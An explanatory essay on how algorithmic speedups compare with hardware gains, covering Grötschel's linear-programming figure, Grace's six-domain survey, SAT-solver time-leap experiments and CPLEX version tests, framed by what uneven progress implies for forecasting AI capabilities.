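# Uneven progress in algorithms across computational problems, and what it suggests about AI capabilities

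## What a speedup is, and why its history matters for AI

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an answer. Algorithmic progress means finding procedures that reach the same answer in fewer steps, so that the same hardware can do more. Better algorithms alone have made some computations thousands or millions of times faster. Other computations take about as many steps as they did decades ago and have sped up mainly because computers have.

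People who study the future of AI care about this record because AI systems are software too. If algorithms usually improve in small, regular steps, AI may do the same, which would give the people responsible for its safety some warning. They would get much less warning if a field can go ten years without progress and then see a thousandfold speedup in a single year. It isn't obvious that the history of sorting or chess carries over to AI, and some terms need defining before we can examine the question properly.

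### Problem classes, instances and running time

A problem class is a family of questions that share one mathematical statement. Sorting a list is a problem class, and so is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a whole number. An instance is one input to a problem class, such as the list 5, 2, 9 or the number 91 (7 × 13). A new algorithm can be much faster on one instance and no faster on another, so it matters whether a claimed speedup applies to a problem class or to a single instance.

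Running time is how long a program takes to solve an instance of a problem. It depends on how many steps the algorithm needs and how many steps the machine performs each second. A better algorithm usually needs fewer steps, and faster hardware performs more of them each second. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a paper for an economics conference, compares fewer steps to a rise in productivity and faster hardware to adding capital or labour. The speedup factor is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same instance. If a program took ten minutes and now takes one, its speedup factor is 10.

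People usually measure hardware progress against Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted in 1965 that the density of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every one to two years. His prediction was about density, and engineers had to invent new processor designs to turn the extra transistors into speed, which they did for decades. A machine that doubles in speed every two years doubles ten times in twenty years, which makes it about 1,000 times faster.

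### How running time grows with the size of the input

Computer scientists mostly compare algorithms by asymptotic complexity, which is how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n, ignoring constant factors. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives the example of putting 1,000 file names in alphabetical order. A simple method might take 0.5(n² + n) steps, which is 500,500 for n = 1,000. Algorithm designers drop the half and the smaller term and write O(n²), meaning that for large inputs the number of steps stays below some constant times n².

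Four common growth rates look like this for a small and a moderate input. Logarithms are base 2, so log n is how many times you can halve n before reaching 1.

| Steps | n = 10 | n = 1,000 | Time for n = 1,000 at a billion steps per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n | 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond |
| n log n | about 33 | about 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| n² | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond |
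| 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹² seconds |

With ten items, the difference between an algorithm that takes n² steps and one that takes 2ⁿ is too small to notice. With a thousand, the 2ⁿ algorithm would take far longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds), and better hardware hardly helps. A machine 1,000 times faster lets it handle only about ten more items in the same time, while the n² algorithm can handle about 32 times as many.

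The speedup factor from a better algorithm also depends on n. Replacing n² steps with n log n steps gives a speedup factor of 3 for ten items, 100 for a thousand and about 50,000 for a million. Such an improvement is scale-dependent, so a single speedup figure means little without the input size. Ignoring constant factors can also mislead, because an algorithm that takes 100n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps on every input of fewer than 100 items.

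An algorithm is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A problem class is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem class whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed Sudoku is. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problem classes have no fast algorithms, but nobody had published a proof either way by late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin wrote about the question in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

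All of this usually describes the worst instance of each size. The instances that a factory or an airline needs to solve are often much easier, so practical speedups can be large even where the worst case hasn't improved.

### The claim that algorithms had beaten hardware

In December 2010, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of senior scientists and engineers who advise the US president, published *Designing a Digital Future*. The report was mostly about federal research funding, but a sidebar argued that in many areas the gains from better algorithms had "vastly exceeded" even the gains from faster processors.

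The evidence came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. It concerned a benchmark production-planning model solved with linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan (such as the cheapest) when the costs and constraints are all weighted sums. Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but it took roughly a minute in 2003. That is a speedup of about 43 million times. Grötschel credited a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and a factor of roughly 43,000 to algorithms.

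Because these factors multiply, researchers compare speedups on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors. If credit were measured in years saved, whichever improvement was counted first would get nearly all of it. Faster processors alone would have cut the 82 years to about 30 days, and better algorithms alone would have cut them to about 17 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the order makes no difference. Processors contributed 3.0 powers of ten and algorithms contributed 4.6, for a total of 7.6.

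On that scale, algorithms contributed about one and a half times as much as processors, a clear lead but a much smaller one than the factors of 43,000 and 1,000 suggest. Algorithms roughly doubled the speed every year for fifteen years, while processors increased it by nearly 60% a year.

The larger weakness is the sample. Sherry and Thompson pointed out that PCAST had drawn a conclusion about "many areas" from linear solvers, which may not resemble algorithms in general. (They later found that about half of textbook problem classes had hardly improved.) The sidebar contains one more number, a speedup factor of roughly 30,000 between 1991 and 2008 for mixed integer programming, which is linear programming with the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. But that figure also came from Grötschel, and from the same branch of mathematics.

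PCAST conceded that improvement in speech recognition, translation and chess is hard to quantify, because it shows up in the quality of the output as much as in running time. The Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) relays a similar point from Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist who had co-chaired the working group behind the PCAST report. Lazowska nevertheless took recent progress in speech, language and vision as a sign that the same pattern held beyond the measurable cases, and he may well have been right, though nobody had measured it.

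### Smooth, lumpy, discontinuous, jagged

A total speedup such as 43,000-fold also doesn't show whether progress was smooth or lumpy. Progress is smooth when it consists of many steps that each contribute a small share of the total logarithmic gain, such as fifteen yearly doublings, which multiply to about 33,000. It is lumpy when a few steps contribute most of that gain, as when one new method brings a factor of 10,000 and fourteen years of refinements bring a factor of 4.

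A discontinuity is a sudden advance that would have taken many years on the earlier trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research project AI Impacts, measures the size of such a jump in years of past progress. If a program has been doubling in speed every year and a new version is suddenly 1,000 times faster, the discontinuity is about ten years. A field can have such a jump and still make most of its progress gradually. If it has gained a factor of 10¹² in all, a thousandfold jump accounts for only a quarter of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

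An AI system has a jagged capability profile when it is strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. For instance, according to figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's research agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in writing inference code (the software that runs a trained model). Jaggedness describes a system at one moment, whereas smoothness and lumpiness describe progress over time. The two may be connected, because problem classes that improve at very different speeds will be far apart at any given date, but this is a conjecture that still needs checking.

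### Grace's survey of six domains

In 2013, Katja Grace looked for more examples of algorithmic progress while she was a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of very capable AI. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) starts from the expectation that the smartest minds will one day be software. Their intelligence could then improve as quickly as their algorithms, so past improvements in algorithms might help predict how that would happen. MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, said the purpose was to shed light on the "microeconomics" of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

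Grace wanted to use data on the speed of past progress to estimate how long an intelligence explosion might take. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in somewhere between six months and five years, an explosion might take about that long. She also wanted to know the size of the jumps, which would bear on how abrupt the transition could be and whether a small group could get ahead of everyone else and stay there. A lucky group gains more from a big insight if the insight improves performance at once than if the benefits arrive gradually over years of tinkering.

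Grace cautioned that past rates of progress are weak evidence about rates after human-level AI, because AI systems that do research may be more productive than human researchers and would probably attract far more investment. Ideally, one would know how much progress a year of a researcher's time produces, but such inputs are difficult to measure, and most of Grace's data are about outputs.

The six domains were:

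- Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true
- the board games chess and Go
- factoring
- simulations in physics
- operations research, mainly mixed integer programming
- machine learning, in which programs learn tasks such as recognising speech or images from data

Across these, Grace found that gains from algorithmic progress had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware progress. Improvements tended to be incremental, "forming a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". The percentages are most naturally read on a logarithmic scale. If hardware gave a factor of 1,000, algorithms would have given a factor of about 32 to 1,000, which is a third to a half of the combined gain on that scale.

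Grötschel's production-planning model comes out at about 150% on the same measure, well above Grace's range. Grace's explanation for such examples was that the problems people talk about may be the ones that improved unusually fast, and that some reports pick fast-improving algorithms to make a case for them. Grace therefore put more trust in competitions than in retrospective studies, and in problems singled out before the progress happened. Grace wrote that many of the estimates should be considered optimistic rather than representative. The warning also applies to the survey's own physics simulations and mixed integer programming results, which both came to notice because of their speedups.

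A few other figures from the time fit this. Robin Hanson, an economist who had read a draft of the survey, collected several in Hanson (2013), *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*. For one class of linear equations, hardware had contributed four powers of ten of speedup over 25 years, and software six. For simulating many bodies that attract one another, hardware had contributed seven over 30 years, and software ten. Software's powers of ten were therefore 150% and about 140% of hardware's, close to Grötschel's ratio. Another source he quoted, on linear programming over about 20 years, found an even split. So the showcase examples do seem to have high ratios, though this is only a handful of numbers.

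A related bias would remain even with careful sampling. Qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Grace gives the example of voice recognition. It is easier to track accuracy in one fixed setting than the range of settings in which the program works well, but users may care more about the range.

The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to be slowing. Progress in machine translation appeared to be slowing when Grace looked at percentage accuracy, but each percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors as accuracy rises. Going from 30% to 31% removes one error in seventy, whereas going from 90% to 91% removes one in ten.

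Hanson was more interested in why hardware and algorithms improve at such similar rates, given that huge companies make hardware while scattered specialists develop algorithms. The best explanation seemed to be that good ideas for algorithms are always plentiful, and faster machines let people try more of them. If so, some of what looks like algorithmic progress is a delayed effect of better hardware, and algorithmic progress should slow when hardware progress does. Hanson also concluded that self-improving software would be less likely to make enormous gains.

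Grace called the survey a collection of first glances, and the 50 to 100% figure has not become much more certain since. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeated it "with low confidence" and noted that the underlying points did not account for anything after 2013, although machine learning in particular had sped up.

The finding that improvements are incremental is also open to challenge. Sherry and Thompson found large but infrequent improvements in textbook algorithms, in contrast to the steady gains from hardware. They counted worst-case steps, whereas Grace mostly looked at contest results, ratings and records, so both could be right about what they measured. It remains to be seen whether progress in each domain has been smooth or lumpy, and whether the answer helps predict which abilities AI systems will gain, and how suddenly.

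## How hardware gains are separated from algorithmic gains

Grötschel credited a factor of 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms, which assumes that the two can be separated. Usually a new program runs on a new machine, so researchers see only the combined speedup. They have four ways to split it: running old and new software on one machine, testing every combination of old and new software and machines, subtracting a hardware trend from total progress, or counting operations on paper. These methods can give very different answers.

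### Four running times and one identity

Take one instance, two programs and two machines. The running times here are invented.

| | Old machine | New machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old program | 1,000 s | 100 s |
| New program | 50 s | 2 s |

The total speedup is 1,000 / 2 = 500. The hardware factor is what the old program gains from the new machine, which is 10. The algorithm factor is what the new program gains on the old machine, which is 20. But 10 × 20 is only 200, so a factor of 2.5 is missing. It belongs to neither source alone and is called the interaction. In base-10 logarithms:

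log(total speedup) = log(hardware) + log(algorithm) + interaction

2.70 = 1.00 + 1.30 + 0.40

The interaction is zero exactly when the new machine speeds up both programs by the same factor. In the example, the new machine makes the old program 10 times faster and the new program 25 times faster, so the interaction is positive. It would be zero if the new program took 5 seconds on the new machine instead of 2, and negative if it took longer than 5.

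When hardware and algorithms interact, the total gain has no single correct split between them. Comparing the old and new programs on the new machine gives an algorithm factor of 100 / 2 = 50, which credits the whole interaction to algorithms. Comparing the two machines using the new program credits it all to hardware.

Real programs often gain unequally from new hardware. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) note in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that old code benefits from higher clock speeds and faster memory. But extra processor cores do almost nothing for a program written for one core, and a 32-bit program can't use more than 4 gigabytes of memory.

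The difference can be large enough to change which algorithm is faster. *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique* (2012) timed two algorithms, MCSa and BBMC, that look for the largest group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. On one instance, BBMC was 2.03 times as fast as MCSa on a machine called Cyprus, but only 0.70 times as fast on a machine called Daleview. Moving from Daleview to Cyprus therefore sped up BBMC 2.9 times as much as it sped up MCSa. *Empirical Algorithmics* (2014) reports that BBMC was faster on every machine when both algorithms were rewritten in the programming language C++, so the reversal depended on the language as well as the hardware. The "algorithm factor" in these studies therefore also includes the effects of the language, the compiler and the programmer's skill.

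### Running old and new software on one machine

The most direct method is to get the old program running on a modern machine, choose instances and a time limit, and time the old and new programs. Both run on the same hardware, so any difference must come from software.

To separate algorithmic gains from hardware gains, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, ran 24 Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers from 1992 to 2022 on processors from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. The solvers were hard to assemble because many download links were dead, and some of the original developers had to search their old computers. Modern compilers rejected some of the old code, and other solvers gave wrong answers because of fixed limits on input size. The team patched these faults, which makes the comparison fairer but means that some of the solvers differ slightly from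 the ones people used at the time.

This method assumes that the chosen machine and instances suit both generations of software. Programs written with modern machines in mind have an advantage on a modern machine, so the measured gain partly reflects how well the software suits the hardware. Newer programs may also have an advantage on the instances, because developers test their ideas on instances from past competitions. For example, the 2022 competition winner grew out of the 2021 winner, and its developers could already see the 2021 instances. To address this, Biere and colleagues used six sets of instances from 2002 to 2022, and newer solvers generally did better on all six. They also acknowledged an interest in the outcome, since all of them had entered or organised the competitions. Even with a perfect comparison, this method doesn't measure how much the hardware contributed.

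### Crossing old and new software with old and new machines

Filling in all four cells of the table also requires an old machine. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) collected old computers from friends and colleagues and chose a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 to compare with a 2.6 GHz Xeon from 2019. They gave each solver 200 instances, with 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per instance, and counted how many it solved.

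In the 2020 version of the experiment, new solvers on the old machine solved 77 to 106 instances, old solvers on the new machine solved 71 to 93, and new solvers on the new machine solved 188 to 195. Twenty years of software progress and twenty years of hardware progress seemed to help about equally, but the gain from hardware depended heavily on the solver. Moving to the new machine let Grasp (1996) solve only 3 more instances, going from 73 to 76, while MapleSAT (2019) solved 118 more, going from 77 to 195.

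The Grasp figure did not survive. Fichte and colleagues had not checked the solvers' answers, and when they did so for a revised version in 2021, they found that a bug in the way Grasp read its input made its behaviour unpredictable. Another old solver, zChaff, had given nine wrong answers. They replaced both and also ran the new processor at a lower, more reproducible speed. These are the revised counts:

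| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 | 33 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 | 53 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 | 62 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 | 83 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 100 | 184 | 84 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 72 | 187 | 115 |

On average, the old solvers solved 41 instances on the old machine. The new machine alone raised this to 91 and new software alone raised it to 92, so hardware and software contributed about equally. Together they raised it to 186, a gain of 145 instances, of which about 50 came from hardware alone, 51 from software alone and 45 only from the combination.

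Those 45 instances are a fragile estimate of the interaction between hardware and software. If an instance counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers in a group solves it, the four counts become 53, 134, 124 and 198. Hardware alone then adds 81 and software alone adds 71, which together slightly exceed the total gain of 145, so the interaction is slightly negative. With 198 of 200 instances solved, there was almost no room for a combined gain to show up. Comparing the average counts as ratios also leaves no positive interaction, since hardware and software each multiplied the count by about 2.2, and 2.2 × 2.2 is slightly more than the actual combined factor of 4.5.

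The identity strictly applies only to running times, and a count of solved instances isn't a speedup factor. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote solvers in the styles of different periods, without tricks for particular hardware. His older-style solver solved 6 instances on each machine, while his modern-style solver, which learns from dead ends in its search, went from 30 to 98. The older method may still have gained from twenty years of hardware progress. It may have solved the same six instances many times faster but still been too slow to solve the next easiest one, as can happen when running time grows exponentially.

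MapleSAT's result is better evidence of a real interaction between hardware and algorithms. MapleSAT had won the 2019 SAT competition, but it solved 33 fewer instances than Glucose on the old machine. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it to modern processors, which have large caches (fast memory close to the processor). If so, some of MapleSAT's algorithmic progress was possible only because hardware had already changed.

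The set-up also biases the comparison in both directions. The old solvers in the revised version date from 2003, so software had 13 to 16 years to improve, while hardware had 20. Equal gains would therefore mean that software improved faster per year. But the team also applied the 512-megabyte limit to the new machine, which had 128 gigabytes, and avoided instances too large for the old one. Both choices understate the gains from hardware.

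Later descriptions have sometimes overstated the result. The paper found "no clear winner" and a slight advantage for new software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reasonably cites it as a sign that algorithms had mattered as much as hardware. But Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* that the same experiment showed that algorithmic progress "dominates", a claim that is hard to support with averages of 91 and 92.

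### Subtracting a hardware trend from total progress

Often nobody has kept the old program or machine, and only a published result is left. Grace describes the usual solution, which is to subtract the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. When progress is measured as a speedup factor, this means dividing the overall speedup by the hardware speedup.

*Signed Network Structural Analysis and Applications with a Focus on Balance Theory* (2019) gives an example of separating hardware gains from algorithmic gains. Its new methods solved some network problems 30 to 545 times faster than the best times published in 2010. Moore's law suggested that computer power doubled four times between 2010 and 2018, a factor of 16. Dividing the speedups by 16 leaves a factor of 1.9 to 34 for better methods. At the upper end, most of that gain would remain even if the hardware estimate were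 off by a fairly large amount, but at the lower end it would disappear if hardware really improved by a factor of 30.

Errors of that size are quite possible. Koch and colleagues measured the hardware factor directly by running the same optimisation program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The average across 33 instances was 21, but individual instances ranged from 16 to nearly 47. In a second test, the average was about 20 when the rest of the new machine was idle and about 10 when it was busy. Across both tests, the factor ranged from 7 to more than 45. A researcher can't tell from a general trend where in that range a particular program falls.

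The method also assumes that the old published time was measured under the conditions reported. *Integer and Constraint Programming Revisited for Mutually Orthogonal Latin Squares* (2021) compared new running times with times published in 2002 for a problem about filling grids with symbols. The 2002 times should have been much longer, because they came from an 866 MHz processor and an unmodified commercial solver, but for grids larger than 10 × 10 they were shorter. Taken literally, this would suggest that algorithms got worse over nearly twenty years. The earlier researchers had probably restricted the search in a way they had not recorded and no longer remembered.

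Whatever improvement remains after subtracting hardware gains is credited to algorithms. That remainder includes the interaction between hardware and algorithms, better compilers, and any error in the hardware trend or the old record.

### Counting operations on paper

The fourth method doesn't run the algorithms on a machine, so it can compare even those that would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. A researcher takes the number of steps that the first and the latest algorithm need for an input of size n, and divides one by the other. Sherry and Thompson did this for 113 textbook problem classes and compared the results with the growth of SPECInt, a standard measure of processor speed.

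In exchange, the method assumes that constant factors cancel out. Sherry and Thompson tested this assumption. Only 11% of the papers in their collection reported the actual number of steps, so they tried to reconstruct the rest from the published descriptions. One sorting method, for example, has four loops that each run n times, which makes 4n steps rather than n. They managed this for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the problem classes, and including the constants hardly changed the calculated improvements. They noted that constants could matter more in the remaining classes, since complicated algorithms may have larger constants and also be harder to reconstruct.

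A speedup calculated from step counts can be badly wrong, as a recent algorithm for shortest paths shows. The algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point. Dijkstra's method from 1959 does this in about n log n steps when each point has only a few links. In 2025 Duan and colleagues found a method that takes about n (log n)^(2/3) steps, an important theoretical result. For a network of 2²⁵ points (about 34 million), log n is 25, so the new method should be faster by a factor of 25^(1/3), or 2.9. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025), in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*, programmed the method and ran it on random networks of that size. The new method took 84 seconds and Dijkstra's took 22, so the new method was slower by a factor of 3.8.

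Suppose the new method's constant is r times as large as the old one's. The new method is then faster only when (log n)^(1/3) is greater than r, or log n is greater than r³. If r is 2, the network must have more than 2⁸ = 256 points. If r is 5, it must have more than 2¹²⁵, or about 4 × 10³⁷. Castro and colleagues estimated that for their own program, the network would need vastly more than 10⁶⁷ points. Because the threshold for log n depends on the cube of r, better programming could quickly reduce the number of points needed, but for now the improvement is only theoretical.

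Counting steps also assumes that every step takes the same time. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) notes that moving data can take longer than calculating with it. The methods that multiply large tables of numbers in the fewest steps are also hard to divide among a graphics chip's many small processors, so they are rarely used. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) notes that the large counting studies cover only exact algorithms. They may therefore miss progress that helps a delivery company that only needs a nearly shortest route. Machine learning has no exact answer to reach, so researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new training method cuts the computation needed to match an old method's performance.

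### How time limits, instances and averages change a speedup factor

Except for counting on paper, all these methods depend on running times for particular instances, and someone has to choose the instances and summarise the results. Here are four invented ones, timed on the same machine:

| Instance | Old program | New program | Speedup factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 s | 5 s | 2 |
| B | 100 s | 10 s | 10 |
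| C | 1,000 s | 10 s | 100 |
| D | never finishes | 100 s | unknown |

A common practice is to stop the old program at the time limit and record the limit as its running time. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, D gets a speedup factor of 100. With a limit of a million seconds it gets 10,000, although neither program has changed.

Researchers can also average speedups in several ways. The arithmetic mean adds the speedup factors and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies the n factors and takes the nth root, which is the same as averaging on a logarithmic scale. A third method divides the old program's total time by the new program's, so the slowest instances almost entirely determine the result.

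| Instances and time limit | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | Ratio of total times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 13 | 37 | 44 |
| All four, limit 10,000 s | 21 | 53 | 89 |
| B, C and D, limit 10,000 s | 46 | 70 | 93 |
| All four, limit 1,000,000 s | 67 | 2,528 | 8,009 |

The same two programs can yield any figure from 13 to about 8,000, depending on choices that a researcher could defend. Leaving out A because it is too easy raises the geometric mean from 21 to 46. The geometric mean is still usually the best choice, because it changes least and fits the logarithmic scale on which hardware and algorithm factors add up. But it can't correct the entry for D, which is only a lower bound because of the time limit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about a well-known optimisation benchmark, where the time limit made the older,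 weaker solvers look better than they were.

Instances like D are common, because people tend to put a problem into a collection when it has given them trouble. Collections are also biased the other way, because users avoid formulating problems in ways that current software can't handle, and those formulations never reach the collection. Koch and colleagues observed that a researcher can reach any speedup factor by adding instances that the old programs can't solve and raising the time limit. They therefore reported separately how much faster the new programs are on instances that both generations can solve and how many instances only the new ones can solve.

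## Linear and integer optimisation: long gains and one large release

Some of the largest documented speedups from better algorithms, including Grötschel's factor of 43,000, come from solvers, the software used for linear and mixed integer programming. Companies have sold solvers in numbered versions for decades, and enough old versions still run that researchers can time them against new ones on the same machine.

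### Linear and integer programs in a small example

Suppose a workshop makes x tables and y cabinets a month. A table earns $500 and takes six days of carpentry and one day of painting. A cabinet earns $400 and takes four days of carpentry and two of painting. The workshop has 24 days of carpentry and 6 days of painting available. In hundreds of dollars, its linear program is:

maximise 5x + 4y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

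The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earns $2,100. If the workshop can't sell half a cabinet, x and y must be whole numbers, which makes this an integer program. If only one of them had to be whole, it would be a mixed integer program. The best whole-number plan is four tables and no cabinets, which earns $2,000. Rounding the original plan doesn't find it, because three tables and two cabinets would take 26 days of carpentry, more than the workshop has, and three tables and one cabinet earn only $1,900. Real models have the same form but can have millions of variables, and the solver also has to prove that no better plan exists.

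### Where the speed comes from

George Dantzig proposed the simplex algorithm for linear programs in 1947. The plans that satisfy all the constraints form a shape with flat sides, and if there is a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. The workshop's shape has four corners, which earn $0, $1,200, $2,000 and $2,100. Simplex moves from a corner to a better neighbouring corner, for example from $0 to $2,000 to $2,100, and stops when no neighbour is better. Each move requires solving a set of equations. Developers can speed up simplex by choosing moves that reach the best corner in fewer steps, or by reducing the computation in each move, mainly by skipping the zeros that fill most of a large model's table of coefficients.

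Dual simplex instead starts with a plan that would earn too much because it breaks some constraints, and repairs it step by step. When someone adds a constraint to a solved model, dual simplex can continue from the old answer.

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, go through the inside of the shape. They add a penalty that grows without limit near the edges, then gradually weaken it so that the plan moves towards the optimum. They need far fewer steps than simplex, but each step requires solving a large set of equations. Several processor cores can share that work, whereas simplex is much harder to split between cores.

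Solvers handle integer programs with branch-and-bound. They first ignore the whole-number requirement, which for the workshop gives $2,100 with 1.5 cabinets. No whole-number plan can earn more. The solver then splits the problem into one branch with at most one cabinet and another with at least two. The second branch earns at most $1,800. The first earns up to $2,067, but with 3⅓ tables, so the solver splits it again. At most three tables gives $1,900 and at least four gives $2,000. The search ends there, after five linear programs, or nodes. With n yes-or-no decisions there can be 2ⁿ final branches, so a solver's speed depends almost entirely on discarding branches early.

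A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that removes fractional plans without removing any whole-number plan. Halving the workshop's carpentry constraint gives 3x + 2y ≤ 12. Adding the painting constraint gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. But x + y must be a whole number, so it can be at most 4. With this cut, the linear program's best plan is four tables, and the solver doesn't need to branch.

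Presolve simplifies a model before the search starts. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes a customer's model with only 51 variables on which branch-and-bound made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million nodes. The constraint 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers that can be negative, illustrates the cause. Branch-and-bound keeps finding fractional solutions with ever larger values of x and y and never finishes. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 to get x + y ≤ 0.5, then tightens it to x + y ≤ 0 because x + y must be a whole number.

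Cuts and presolve matter so much because a solver spends most of its effort proving that no better plan exists. Lodi (2024), in *Mixed-Integer Programming*, cites an experiment in which giving the solver the best plan at the start only halved the average running time. Shrinking the search can save far more. On one of Bixby's supply-chain models, the solver CPLEX searched 489,870 nodes in its 1997 version and 12 in its 2007 version, which added 215 cuts. Faster hardware can't explain that drop, since it only gets through the same nodes sooner.

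### Bixby's tests of old and new versions

Robert Bixby co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its rival Gurobi. In November 2002 he started running the first version of CPLEX, from 1988, on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of machine, a 2 GHz Pentium 4, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the first version.

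This is almost certainly the model in Grötschel's example, because the algorithm factor matches and 29.8 days multiplied by the hardware factor of 1,000 is 82 years. The factor of 43,000 was therefore measured, but the 82 years was calculated by this multiplication. According to slides from Gurobi (2015), the algorithm was Dantzig's primal simplex, so the gain seems to have come from refining a method from 1947.

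In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) reports that algorithms sped up linear programs by an average factor of about 3,300 between 1988 and 2004, compared with about 1,600 from machines. For each model, he used the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier. The famous production-planning model gained about 13 times as much from algorithms as the average linear program, which fits Grace's suspicion that the examples people talk about improved unusually fast.

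Hardly anyone had expected even the average gain. In the mid-1980s, after nearly forty years of development, most people thought simplex could be improved little further. Narendra Karmarkar published a practical interior-point method in 1984, and competition from it helped revive work on simplex.

For integer programs, Bixby tested twelve versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on identical machines. He used almost 1,900 real-world models and stopped each run after 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours). He multiplied the speedups between consecutive versions to get a total speedup of 29,530. Most steps were modest, but three stood out. The first was a speedup of 3.1, and the second, in 1994, was about 5.5, due to a mature dual simplex. The largest came with CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. Bixby reports it as more than tenfold, while Grötschel and Nešetřil (2023), in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*,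 call it almost tenfold. Either way, it accounts for only a little over a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 1998 release was large because its developers had a backlog of unused ideas. Researchers had used cuts to solve a 42-city route-planning problem in 1954, and Ralph Gomory had published a general method for generating cuts by 1958. In 1983 and 1987, two research groups modified commercial solvers and showed that cuts and presolve could solve real models that had looked intractable. But the companies kept selling solvers that used essentially the branch-and-bound methods of the 1970s. For CPLEX 6.5, the developers tried to include as many of the unused ideas as they could. They combined nine families of cuts with presolve, a dozen quick methods for finding good plans, and better rules for choosing where to branch.

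So the jump was much more in the commercial software than in what researchers knew. It would have surprised anyone who followed only the commercial versions, but a reader of the papers from 1983 and 1987 would have had good reason to expect a large gain. MINTO, a research solver from around 1991, already used cuts systematically. Part of the backlog had been proven only recently, though. Many specialists had thought Gomory's cuts useless in practice until researchers revisited them in 1996.

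### Why the same two versions also give a factor of 68

Andrea Lodi compared the first and last of these versions, skipping the ten in between. According to Koch and colleagues, the geometric mean of the speedups on 1,734 models was 67.9, with the same time limit of 30,000 seconds. That is far below the other figure for the same two versions, 29,530.

It isn't the multiplication itself. If the models stay the same, multiplying the geometric means of consecutive versions gives exactly the same answer as comparing the first with the last, because the times of the versions in between cancel. But Bixby's models didn't stay the same. For each pair of neighbouring versions, he used only the models that at least one of the two could solve. An invented example with a limit of 1,000 seconds shows what this does:

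| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| B | unsolved | unsolved | 10 s |

From version 1 to version 2, only A counts, and the speedup is 100. From version 2 to version 3, the speedup is 1 for A and 100 for B (the limit of 1,000 seconds divided by 10), so the geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives 1,000. Comparing version 1 directly with version 3 gives 100 for each model, and so 100 overall. The extra factor of 10 appears because the first step leaves out B, whose measured speedup there would have been 1.

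Something like this must have happened on a large scale, because the 1991 version could solve only 15% of a set of 1,852 models and the 2007 version could solve 67%. If Lodi's 1,734 models came from that set, the 2007 version failed on at least 490 of them. If each of those counted as a speedup of 1, leaving them out would raise Lodi's average from 68 to about 360. Most of the remaining gap would then come from models that were added to Bixby's comparison only when some version was about to solve them.

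The figure of 67.9 is too low, because the time limit makes the 1991 version look faster than it was. Bixby called the figure of 29,530 a "projected" improvement. It assumes that models too hard for the early versions would have gained as much from each early step as the easier models did. That assumption could be roughly right or even too cautious, since hard models tend to gain more, but checking it would mean letting the 1991 version run for years.

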